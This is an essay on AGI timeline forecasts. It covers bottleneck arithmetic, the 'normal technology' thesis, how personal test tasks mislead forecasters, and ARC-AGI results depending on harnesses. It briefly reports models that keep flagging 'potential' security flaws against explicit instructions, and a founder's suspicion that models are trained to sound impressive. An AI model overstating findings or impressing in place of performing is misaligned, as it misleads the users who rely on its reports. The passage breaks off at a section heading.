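Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online store for PC games, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040. He gave these forecasts in a conversation with Daniel Kokotajlo, published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

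Erdil expects automating most work to take a long time because AI still lacks some of the necessary abilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect it to take a long time, but mainly because organisations change slowly, however good the models get. Evidence against one of these positions may not weaken the other.

### Erdil's forecast

Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion, a burst of self-improvement that leaves AI more competent than any human expert, before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that this difference is not huge, and that even a 20% chance is high enough for society to need a plan.

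They differ mainly over a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI companies have fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data, but better AI uses both more efficiently, which produces still better AI, and the cycle repeats many times. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks this could happen, but he finds the evidence too weak to give it a high probability.

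His forecast is therefore very spread out. Assuming an intelligence explosion would soon lead to full automation, about 20% of his probability falls before 2029 or shortly after, another 30% between then and 2040, and the remaining half after 2040. His median is 2040, only 14 years away, so "decades" describes the later half of his forecast better than it describes the median.

Erdil's forecast used to be later. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) gave a median of about 20 years, or roughly 2045, for the full automation of remote work. His newer forecast is for full automation, which presumably includes physical jobs that should take longer to automate, so his date for remote work is now probably more than five years earlier than it was. He was never sceptical of automation itself. In 2025 he told Patel that he expected explosive economic growth, and he was then launching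 Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work.

At the time, Erdil based his view on what models could not do. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he considered agency, common sense and physical skill much harder to build than specialised intelligence. He was speaking with Matthew Barnett, a colleague whose timelines were much shorter. The person who posted the summary had not heard the recording, so the details may be off.

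The mathematical results of 2026 don't weaken this argument much, because mathematics is a specialised skill. Coding agents weaken it more, because a model that can often finish a week-long software project has some of the agency that Erdil thought would be slow to arrive. This may be one reason his dates have moved.

### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI makes eight of them go ten times faster. Those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, the other two stay as they were, and the job now takes 2.8 hours. It goes about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

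S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.8 and s = 10, the formula gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.08) = 3.57. Computer scientists call it Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | That part goes 10 times faster | That part goes 100 times faster | That part takes no time |
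|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once AI is fairly fast, making it faster saves little more time unless it can also do more of the job. In the ten-hour example, the two hours of work that AI can't do went from a fifth of the worker's time to 71% of it.

The formula gives no dates, and on its own it is a weak argument for a small effect. An economy growing 2% a year would need about 64 years to become 3.6 times as productive. The formula also assumes that the parts of a job happen one after another and that the slow part stays the same size.

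### Computing power and experiments in AI research

Experiments may be the slow part of AI research. A researcher with a new training method has to test it, and how long the run takes depends on the available chips. If half the time between an idea and a result is spent waiting for chips, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace. Linch (2026) says in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists at Los Alamos who thought twice as fast would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time.

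METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. This is compatible with the bottleneck, but if AI caused all of the doubling, the bottleneck can't have taken up much more than half of the process. If research work was 60% of the process, the formula implies that AI made that work six times faster. If it was only 50%, no speed-up would have been enough.

A one-off doubling is also different from a runaway process. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, that each doubling in the efficiency of its software doubles the work it gets through per month, and that each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before. The next doubling then takes

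1.5 / 2 = 0.75

times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the whole endless series would fit into four years, so progress runs away until it meets some physical limit. But suppose that experiments matter as much as labour, so that research output grows only with the square root of the labour. The next doubling then takes

1.5 / √2 ≈ 1.06

times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows. The AI is equally good in both cases, and ideas get harder to find at the same rate. Only the importance of experiments has changed.

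Nobody has measured these quantities well. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, think the evidence suggests that the feedback could outweigh the diminishing returns. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Naam relied partly on the absence of any signs of runaway acceleration. METR's report has since weakened that argument, though a doubling at one company over a year is still well short of runaway acceleration.

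Some people who build models also take a middle view. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expected at least a year of rapid progress, with coding assistants solving engineering problems that had once looked very hard. He still argued that self-improvement would not lead to a fast takeoff.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's economic effects to take decades because adoption is slow. They separated progress in AI methods from the building of useful products and from the adoption of those products. They counted electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they allowed that AI could have enormous effects, but they rejected treating it as something like a new species that will act on society from outside.

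Readers often took this as a claim that AI was overrated. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told people who had adopted their view after the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that they might have misunderstood it. Because the thesis is about adoption, the quality of a new model is weak evidence for or against it. Critics can fairly ask what would count against it, and the obvious answer is rapid change in how organisations work.

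In the latest version of this argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept more of AI's power than earlier versions did. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than those abilities will. They also used the piece to announce a research organisation called STABL on 10 November.

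Their example is medicine. AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. If finding a drug took four years and testing it took eight, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.5 times faster. Many people don't ask how to shorten the trials, either because they think superintelligence will remove such obstacles or because they regard existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues see the length of the delay as partly a choice, and want to ask whether trials could be faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

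They also doubt that models are equally good at all parts of AI research, and see a growing gap between performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. In a September Substack note, Narayanan set these capability limits aside because developers might overcome them soon, and argued that a human bottleneck would remain anyway.

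Narayanan wrote the note in response to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does. He warned against inferring from the automation of tasks that a whole process will be automated, then that progress will speed up, and finally that an intelligence explosion will follow. People can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify. The work between those tasks is essential but hard to write down, and it would remain, so even automating every task in most office jobs would not cause a sudden change.

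Narayanan also thinks the human bottleneck is desirable because it keeps people in control. The forecast therefore depends partly on what companies decide. OpenAI has said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely, but a competitor might decide otherwise.

### What happened in software

Software is a good test of these ideas because AI is further along there than in other professions and faces few regulatory barriers. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe the job as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it to users. AI compresses the middle layer, but they think more capable models alone won't automate the outer two. They also regard several stories of mass layoffs as "AI washing", including the 4,000 job cuts that the payments company Block attributed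 to AI in February.

According to Narayanan, many teams had AI writing nearly all of their code by September. They were releasing software only somewhat faster, with unclear benefits for users, and they still needed engineers.

Narayanan admits that this precedent may not hold as AI takes over more of the tasks in AI research, but he treats it as the default expectation.

The bottleneck formula shows how a large gain in coding can turn into a moderate gain in releases. Suppose that AI makes a team's coding three times as fast, that everything else stays the same, and that the team then releases software 1.3 times as often. Coding must have been about 35% of the work behind a release:

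p = (1 − 1/1.3) / (1 − 1/3) ≈ 0.35

Even instant coding would raise this team's releases by only about 53%.

The amount of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much a firm will produce. Results in software so far are weaker evidence about future models. A model that only wrote code faster would run into the same limit, but one that could also choose features, test them and handle complaints would speed up a larger share of the work. We can't tell from earlier tools when that will happen. Benefits to users may also lag behind the code by months, and they depend on how much new software people want, which may not change even if engineers and models improve.

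### Replies from people who expect AGI soon

Most of the replies dispute the assumption that the slow part stays the same size. Kokotajlo, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, said that predictions of deep learning hitting a wall have a terrible track record. Automating 95% of a job instead of 80% raises the limit on the overall speed-up from five times to 20 times, so a forecast based on today's share can quickly become wrong. Companies also have a reason to work on the bottleneck. Once code takes little effort to produce, a company has more reason to automate testing, and the people who used to write code can help with whatever is delaying the release.

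Patel applies this to AI research. He grants that GPT-6 is still narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't do his video editor's job. He expects progress in AI research to remove such limits, with one year bringing as much improvement as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6. New learning methods tend to be general. The transformer, for example, was invented for translation but also works for images.

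Patel also has some evidence about data, which Erdil treats as roughly fixed. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it better and generating synthetic data. AI researchers can do this without expertise in other fields, so AI that could do their job could presumably do it too. That weakens the case for a data bottleneck, but filtering text won't produce records of skills that nobody has written down, and it won't reduce the cost of experiments.

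Another reply is that firms reorganise to remove bottlenecks. Both camps can cite the standard example, electricity. Electric motors provided about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half in 1919. At first, owners often replaced the steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Reorganisation removed the bottleneck, but it took decades. People with short timelines expect AI to be quicker because it needs no new wiring, can help with the redesign, and lets new firms start without the old layout. Software firms have had only a year or two to reorganise around AI, so it is too early to say that they can't.

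### Dates of capability and dates of use

Many definitions of AGI concern what machines could do, not whether anyone uses them for it, so slow adoption wouldn't delay AGI under those definitions. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that a system outperformed professionals at almost every desk task in 2030 and still expect most offices to be full of people in 2045. They disagree with AI companies mainly about adoption, whereas Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about capability. Survey respondents don't always distinguish capability from adoption, which may partly explain the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations.

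The work that Narayanan places between the tasks is harder to classify. One way is to ask whether an AI with the same information and authority as the employee would do it as well. Patel would presumably be glad to hand over his video editing, and no regulator stops him, so there the model is not good enough. If a hospital's AI diagnoses as well as its doctors but the law requires a doctor's signature, the law delays its use. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, the delay comes from how long side effects take to appear, and neither a better model nor a more willing hospital would remove it.

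Within AI companies, the date when AI becomes capable of the work is hard to separate from the date when people adopt it. The people who build a model can start using it the same day, with no customers to persuade and few rules to satisfy, and this early use can speed up the next advance. Slow adoption outside those companies may delay progress. Revenue from ordinary customers pays for much of the computing power that experiments need, so if hospitals, banks and law firms take decades to change how they work, AI companies may be able to afford fewer chips, which would delay more capable models.

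## What a failed test shows: trying each new model on one's own tasks

Many people who use AI for work keep a few tasks that they try on every new model. This habit is sensible, but it tends to make them pessimistic about AI progress. When a new model has much higher benchmark scores but fails the same tasks as the last one, the user decides that the scores mean little. After five or six such releases, the user may naturally suspect that AI has stopped improving.

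Several people who reasoned at least partly this way in 2025 published their conclusions, so we can check how well they did.

### A security start-up

In June 2024 four friends began building a tool that uses AI to find security holes in software. Their customers' programs are too large for a model to read all at once, so the tool has to find its way around the code, work out what the program is supposed to protect, and find where that protection fails. Within three months Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was clearly better at this than the OpenAI model they had been using. The new model came close to the maximum score on their private benchmark almost immediately.

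Most later releases disappointed them. In early 2025 one of the founders reported that the next version of Claude had brought a minor improvement and Claude 3.7 Sonnet an even smaller one. No other new model had made a significant difference, either on the private benchmark or in helping the company's developers find new bugs. These included OpenAI's first reasoning models, despite their impressive scores in mathematics and programming. The tool had improved a lot, but through ordinary engineering. Founders of AI start-ups in other industries mostly reported similar experiences.

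The founder considered three explanations. AI companies might be cheating on benchmarks, benchmarks might resemble exams too much to predict useful work, or the models might be clever enough but trained to sound impressive. The third matched a problem the founder's company had every day. Its customers wanted to hear only about flaws that an attacker could exploit in a live product, but models kept reporting "potential" problems even when told to report only those flaws.

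Cheating can't have been the whole explanation. The search company Kagi tests models on questions that it says are not online, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% on them, compared with 44% for the previous version. Models were getting better at short, self-contained questions, as one would expect if the founder's second explanation was right.

After Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025, a reader asked the founder whether anything had changed. The founder replied, "Completely different", and called the vulnerabilities that the company was finding with OpenAI's latest coding models "crazy".

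### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *A Bear Case* (2025) that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. Part of his evidence came from trying the models himself. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, impressed him at first because its summaries seemed dense and intelligent. On closer reading, he decided that most of the content was poor. On subjects he knew well, he thought writing a report from scratch would be easier than fixing one of the tool's.

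He concluded that people do much of the work they credit to models. If someone brainstorms with a chatbot and picks the one good idea out of ten, the person has supplied the judgment. He also noticed that a model could do one task and fail at a very similar one, even when any person who could do the first could do the second. This suggested to him that models solve problems close to those in their training data and generalise much less than they seem to.

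Ruthenis gave this view a probability of about 80%. He expected language models to be useful tools in the 2030s but not to run projects on their own. He expected AGI to come from a different approach, in roughly five to 15 years. He thought AI would not "solve" mathematics, but if it did, he did not know what would follow, and the rest of his predictions might be wrong.

In August 2025 he said he too would bet on models reaching an eight-hour time horizon by 2027, and perhaps much sooner. He didn't think this would mean much, because a model might complete longer and longer tasks by applying bigger templates from its training data. He thought even a model with a horizon of more than a year might not be AGI, though he admitted that would be very weird.

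This makes his position hard to test. When a reader asked what would change his mind, he listed some observations, and another reader complained that the list amounted to waiting until language models were AGI. A third defended him, pointing out that people have often wrongly assumed that a task, such as chess, required general intelligence. That defence is fair, but a test that models pass only when AGI arrives gives no advance warning of it.

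His exception for mathematics is more useful. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but it has solved a Millennium Prize problem, far more than he expected in early 2025. By his own account, this should make him less sure of the other predictions.

### Wyeth's bet

Cole Wyeth studies AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that no real computer could run. In late 2024 he suspected that language models had reached a plateau. Their test scores were still rising, but he gave more weight to his own experience with them. He found that they could introduce him to an unfamiliar software library and catch simple bugs, but do little else. He could usually predict which problems they would help with, and that set had barely grown in a year or two. He later guessed that they had made him about 1% less productive.

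Wyeth then bet against Daniel Kokotajlo on whether any model would reach a time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's tasks, at 50% success, by 2027. Wyeth expected progress to stall between four and 16 hours. He thought tasks of that length would require a model to build a detailed understanding of a new situation, which he doubted language models could do.

In August 2025 the best result was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. At 80% success its horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, noted at the time. Reaching eight hours at 50% success would take

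log₂(8 / 2.28) ≈ 1.8 doublings

At seven months per doubling, that would happen around the end of August 2026, and at four months, in March. Wyeth was therefore betting that the trend would break within about two doublings. Traders on a prediction market about the bet favoured Kokotajlo.

By December, Wyeth had begun to trust the trend and thought he might lose the bet. In February 2026 METR measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and he conceded. For a couple of months he had expected to lose, but the score still surprised him, and he now thought very short timelines more likely than not. Kokotajlo asked him to give the money to the charity GiveDirectly. According to Wyeth, both of them had hoped that Kokotajlo would lose.

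Wyeth could have refused to concede, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 went as low as 5.3 hours. One forum commenter dismissed the result as noise and said the model was not much better than Opus 4.5. But GPT-6 Astra has since reached a horizon of about a working week, which leaves little doubt about who won.

Wyeth says he underestimated how far reasoning models would improve, and had been very sceptical that reinforcement learning would work so well on the same kind of network. He suspects that his expertise in ideal agents doesn't help much with such forecasts, and that hope kept him from seeing AI companies as competent. He still considered long sequences of decisions, such as those in a Pokémon game, the models' biggest weakness, but said he might be overcorrecting.

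Another such forecast, Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), has a year left to run. Lunt based it on a sense of where models fail, gained from using them on real programming problems. It predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would not outperform most programmers, people would broadly agree that language models were reaching a plateau, and AI would produce important scientific breakthroughs only by accident. The prediction about breakthroughs already looks bad after this year's results in mathematics. The one about programmers is harder to judge because it depends on how much of a programmer's job one counts.

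### What private tests get right

These testers had good reasons to trust their own tasks. A private task is unlikely to be in a model's training data, and no AI company can tune a model to it. The tester also usually knows the subject well enough to notice when a polished answer is wrong.

Private tasks also tend to be closer to real work. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review of the whole result for code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for real open-source projects. Reviewers considered none of the four contributions they checked that had passed the tests ready to use. Four is a very small sample. If 35% of such contributions were acceptable, a reviewer would still reject all four about 18% of the time (0.65⁴). But in March 2026, METR similarly reported that many contributions that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a popular programming benchmark, would not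 be accepted by the projects they were written for.

METR suggested that this helps explain why AI tools slowed experienced developers down in a randomised trial, even though many of their tasks took about an hour, which was about the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newer models have not closed the gap between their performance on tidy and messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists this gap among the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. Some of the best attempts to measure it use odd settings, including simulated vending machines and a real café with an AI manager. Because public tests are this limited, someone who has spent a year trying models on a real job has evidence that benchmark designers don't.

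### Why steady progress can look like repeated failure

The trouble starts when a tester records only whether the model finished the job. Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that one mistake ruins it, and that the model has the same independent chance p of getting each step right. Its chance of completing the task is then

P(success) = p⁵⁰

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing the task | Chance that five attempts all fail |
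|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 97% |
| 95% | 8% | 67% |
| 98% | 36% | 10% |
| 99% | 61% | 1% |

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and any mistake makes the whole attempt fail. A model that improves from 90% to 95% accuracy per step makes half as many mistakes, but someone who tries the task five times will probably still see five failures. Improving from 98% to 99% also halves the mistakes, but it takes the model from usually failing the task to usually succeeding. The tester sees a couple of useless releases followed by a sudden breakthrough, although the error rate fell with every release.

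A different measure would have shown the progress. The number of steps that a model has an even chance of completing is

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

which gives about 7, 14, 34 and 69 steps for the four models in the table. METR's time horizon is a similar measure, with hours of human work in place of steps, which is one reason why people who follow it tend to see steady growth where individual testers see failure.

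Real agents can also detect and correct some of their mistakes. If a model that is 95% reliable on each step learns to correct half of its errors, its effective reliability rises to 97.5%, and its chance of completing the task rises from 8% to 28%. This makes sudden improvements more likely, since a model can get better at individual steps and at checking them at the same time.

But some failures may not hide progress. If the model can't do one of the 50 steps, its chance of success is zero, even if its reliability on the other 49 rises to 99.9%. Wyeth and Ruthenis believed roughly this about long tasks. To distinguish the two cases, testers need a record of where each attempt went wrong, not just whether it passed. Mistakes in different places on every run suggest that the model is unreliable, while repeated failure at the same step suggests that it lacks an ability.

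The start-up's experience fits the all-or-nothing pattern, since its tool had to get several difficult things right before it could report a real vulnerability. But it doesn't prove the pattern, because OpenAI and Anthropic may also have put more effort into security, which would make the sudden improvement partly a real jump in that field.

### How much one failure should change a forecast

Even a real failure may be weak evidence about AGI. Take someone who gives a 50% chance that AGI is near, meaning within five years, say. They try a hard task on a new model, and think that it would fail 80% of the time if AGI is near and 95% of the time if it isn't. If the model fails, Bayes' rule gives

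P(near | failure) = (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 46%

The failure was likely either way, so it moves the forecast by only four points. Four independent failures have a larger effect:

odds = (0.80 / 0.95)⁴ ≈ 0.50, or a probability of about 33%

However, failures are rarely independent. If a model fails four tasks because the harness never shows it the relevant file, the tester has found only one problem, and the probability should stay near 46%. Successive releases also often fail for the same reason, particularly when a company trains them in similar ways and the tester reuses the same prompts.

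A success is much stronger evidence than a failure. On the same assumptions, the model passes 20% of the time if AGI is near and 5% of the time if it isn't, so one pass raises the probability from 50% to 80%. About eight independent failures would cancel that out. Someone who has watched models fail a favourite task for two years and then sees one complete it should therefore change their mind quickly, as Wyeth did.

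The result depends heavily on the 80%. A sceptic might say that if AGI were near, models would already fail such a task only 30% of the time. A single failure would then lower the probability from 50% to 24%. People who draw different conclusions from the same failure may disagree about this number, which they seldom state. For a task at the edge of what models can do, 80% seems more reasonable than 30%, because models have often failed a task a year or so before they could do it. For a task that any new employee could do in the first week, 30% is easier to defend.

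### Which tasks stay on the list

Testers also tend to drop the tasks that models can do and keep the ones they fail. Once a model reliably fixes a certain kind of bug, testers have little reason to keep checking, and the task becomes part of ordinary work.

Suppose a tester starts with 20 tasks that no model can solve. Each new model solves a quarter of the remaining tasks, and the tester then drops those from the list. After four releases, about six tasks are left. Models have gone from solving none of the original 20 to solving about 14, but the tester has seen each new model fail three-quarters of the list. If the tester also adds harder tasks to replace the solved ones, new models can keep failing most of the list indefinitely, even as they improve.

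A new model's failure is weaker evidence against near-term AGI when the tasks were chosen because earlier models failed them, since such tasks are hard for the next model whether or not AGI is near. If the chance of failure is 95% when AGI is near and 98% when it is not, one failure lowers a 50% forecast of near-term AGI only to 49%. With chances of 80% and 95%, it would lower the forecast to 46%.

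A list that stays the same for too long creates the opposite problem. If an early model already gets nearly everything right, a better one can't score much higher. The start-up's founder had said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet quickly began to saturate the company's benchmark, and a commenter reasonably asked whether this was why later models seemed to add so little. Saturation can't be the whole explanation, because the developers weren't finding more bugs either.

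### Old harnesses and cheaper models

A company that sells an AI product spends months tuning its harness for one model, then swaps in a new model to see whether the score goes up. Suppose the old model scores 35% in a basic harness and 50% in the tuned one, while the new model would score 50% in the basic harness and 65% in one tuned for it. If the tuning for the old model doesn't help the new one, both will score 50% in the company's harness, and the company will see no progress.

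Something like this probably affected the early reasoning models. METR got its best results from OpenAI's reasoning models by using a substantially different harness. Another tester of security software had seen the same disappointing results as the start-up, but did not know whether those models lacked ability or just needed different prompts, and had not yet seriously tried to find out. According to a developer of a coding agent, Anthropic had trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look for the files it needed, and much of the model's advantage disappeared if the harness chose the files in advance.

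Ruthenis instead takes the need for elaborate harnesses as evidence against the models. He thinks that if they had any real general ability, even the crude agent software of early 2023 would have brought it out. He has a point, since employers don't spend months adjusting the office to each new employee. But employees do get tools, instructions and access to files, and a model without these is at a disadvantage, much like a new employee without a computer. His argument has also become weaker as models have improved. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) found that a moderately good harness is enough for models to complete some enormous programming tasks.

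The start-up did not try GPT-4.5, then OpenAI's largest model, because it could never have afforded to use it in its product. Wyeth, who lives in Canada, believed in late 2024 that he couldn't get the latest Claude there, and said his experience tended to be a couple of months out of date. These are good reasons for not using a model, but they limit the results to models that were affordable or available, while a forecast of AGI depends on the best models that exist.

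### The same mistakes in the other direction

Enthusiasts make most of these errors in reverse. They may try a model on dozens of tasks, remember the few that went amazingly well and share those. They may also run a task many times and count the best attempt. A model that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in eight attempts with probability

1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

Producing a correct answer among eight attempts is a real ability if a computer can pick out the correct one. If nobody knows which of the eight is right, the user still has a tool that is wrong four times out of five.

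The start-up's founder gave a good example from security. XBOW, an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reached the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a site where companies invite people to report flaws in their software. The founder objected that the leaderboard didn't measure money earned, and that XBOW had submitted almost all its reports to programmes that paid nothing, where it had little competition. The flaws it found were real, but it mostly wasn't beating the best human experts at their own work, despite what its rank suggested.

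Pleasant writing can mislead enthusiasts, just as Deep Research at first misled Ruthenis. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in early 2025, users said it felt much smarter, but Ruthenis suspected the company had mainly improved its personality.

Relying on a single chart is risky too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models for much of 2025. Solving one more of the 14 raises a model's success rate in that range by seven percentage points. Because the tasks' topics were public, a company could also have trained on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

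Success rates make an even bigger difference. Redwood Research expected that by the end of 2026, models would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a horizon more like hours or days at 90% reliability. Quoting only one of these figures would make models sound either ready to replace whole departments or like unreliable assistants. Redwood Research put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at slightly under 30%, about double its earlier estimate.

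### A test that could move either side

A better private test would need to avoid both sets of errors. It would be more work than trying a few favourite prompts on release day, but a small company or a determined individual could do it:

1. Choose about 30 tasks from real work before the next model comes out, and keep them offline. Include some that current models always complete, some they complete occasionally and some they never do. Keep every task on the list after a model solves it.
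2. Divide long tasks into stages and record the first mistake that the model fails to correct.
3. Run each task at least five times, and report the average success rate as well as the share of tasks that the model completes every time.
4. Use the best available model, even if it is too expensive for daily use. Spend the same number of hours adapting the harness to each new model, and then run the old model in the new harness too, to see how much of any gain comes from the software.
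5. Give some of the tasks to a competent person with the same instructions. Have an expert grade all the results without knowing which came from a model.

Thirty tasks are enough to detect a large change but not a small one. If each model attempted every task once, a rise in the success rate from 40% to 60% would be about 1.6 standard errors, which could easily be luck. Running each task several times helps, and so does comparing the two models task by task, because some tasks are harder than others for both.

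The tester should also write down in advance how likely each result would be if AGI were near and if it weren't. A test is useful when these probabilities are far apart. Suppose a tester gives a new model a 60% chance of completing at least half of the never-solved tasks if AGI is near, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the tester initially thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, a pass raises that forecast to 75% and a failure lowers it to 33%. An optimist and a sceptic who agreed on the 60% and 20% beforehand would have to move their forecasts in the same direction after seeing the result.

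Wyeth did part of this. While still a sceptic, he said that horizons of eight to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's tasks are tidier than the ones he had in mind, so he could have argued in February that his condition had not been met, but he changed his forecast anyway.

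## What a passed test shows: puzzles, benchmarks and open mathematical problems

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, has spent years trying to write a test that a system cannot pass by memorising. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Much simplified, his measure is

intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of (skill reached × novelty of the task) / (prior knowledge + practice)

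Suppose two people play a new card game equally well, one after ten hands and the other after 10,000. They would get the same score on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the first player far higher. He distrusts skill as a measure of intelligence because, if a developer supplies enough examples, even a system that learns very slowly will become good at almost anything.

His organisation, ARC Prize, therefore defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system that did every desk job well after training on a billion examples of each could count as AGI under definitions based on performance alone, such as the expert panel's, but not under Chollet's.

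### The ARC puzzles

Mitchell describes a typical puzzle in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one, as in her group's study of o3. The rule in this puzzle is roughly "find the largest rectangle and copy what is inside it".

Other puzzles use different rules, so learning this rule helps little with the next puzzle. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, small numbers, shapes and space, not language or specialist knowledge. Chollet wrote 1,000 of them and kept 200 private.

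Models took about five years to do well on the first version. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on a set of 100 unpublished puzzles, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize released a harder version in March 2025, and the o3 model that OpenAI put on sale scored only 3% on it, while ordinary people averaged 60%.

Some sceptics took the 3% as clear evidence that models were far from general intelligence, and expected modest improvement over the next two years. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 contest, which limits computing power, reached 24%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 95%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 92.5%.

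| Version | Released | An earlier score | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% (o3, April 2025) | 95.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, the best at first) | 62.7% or 99.9% |

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with 135 small turn-based games that come without instructions. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal, and reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. The test also counts actions, and the human baseline for each level is the median number taken by the people who completed it.

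R&D World reports that the leading models at first scored no higher than 0.5%. A few weeks later, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were still below 1%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. Six months after the release, Astra had nearly completed the test, though that depends on which harness one counts.

### What the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% means

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's model. It supplies all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses conversations that get too long.

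| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects Astra's score. Even at the lowest setting, Astra scores 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard harness. It seems that Astra can work out the games but, in the standard harness, often loses track of what it has worked out.

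Astra's 99.9% is probably the fairer score to compare with people's, because the human testers didn't forget their reasoning after every move, but 62.7% is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on the same harness is still very large.

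ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should also be able to solve the games in the standard harness. This is reasonable, because a model that works on one project for months will produce more reasoning than any harness can preserve, so it will have to decide what is worth writing down. Astra is much worse at deciding what to write down than at solving the games.

The adapter uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer, so the higher score is not a trick. But harnesses can make a large difference. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. Either Opus 5 already had most of the ability it needed, or Nvidia's software supplied some of that ability.

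With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so in Chollet's terms it needed very little practice. ARC Prize had expected people to still use fewer actions than models even after models could finish the games.

But his measure also divides by prior knowledge, which an action count leaves out. Astra had already trained on a vast amount of data, which may have included many similar games. Its best run cost $18,817 and covered only some of the 135 games, so it cost at least $139 per game on average, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game.

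### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

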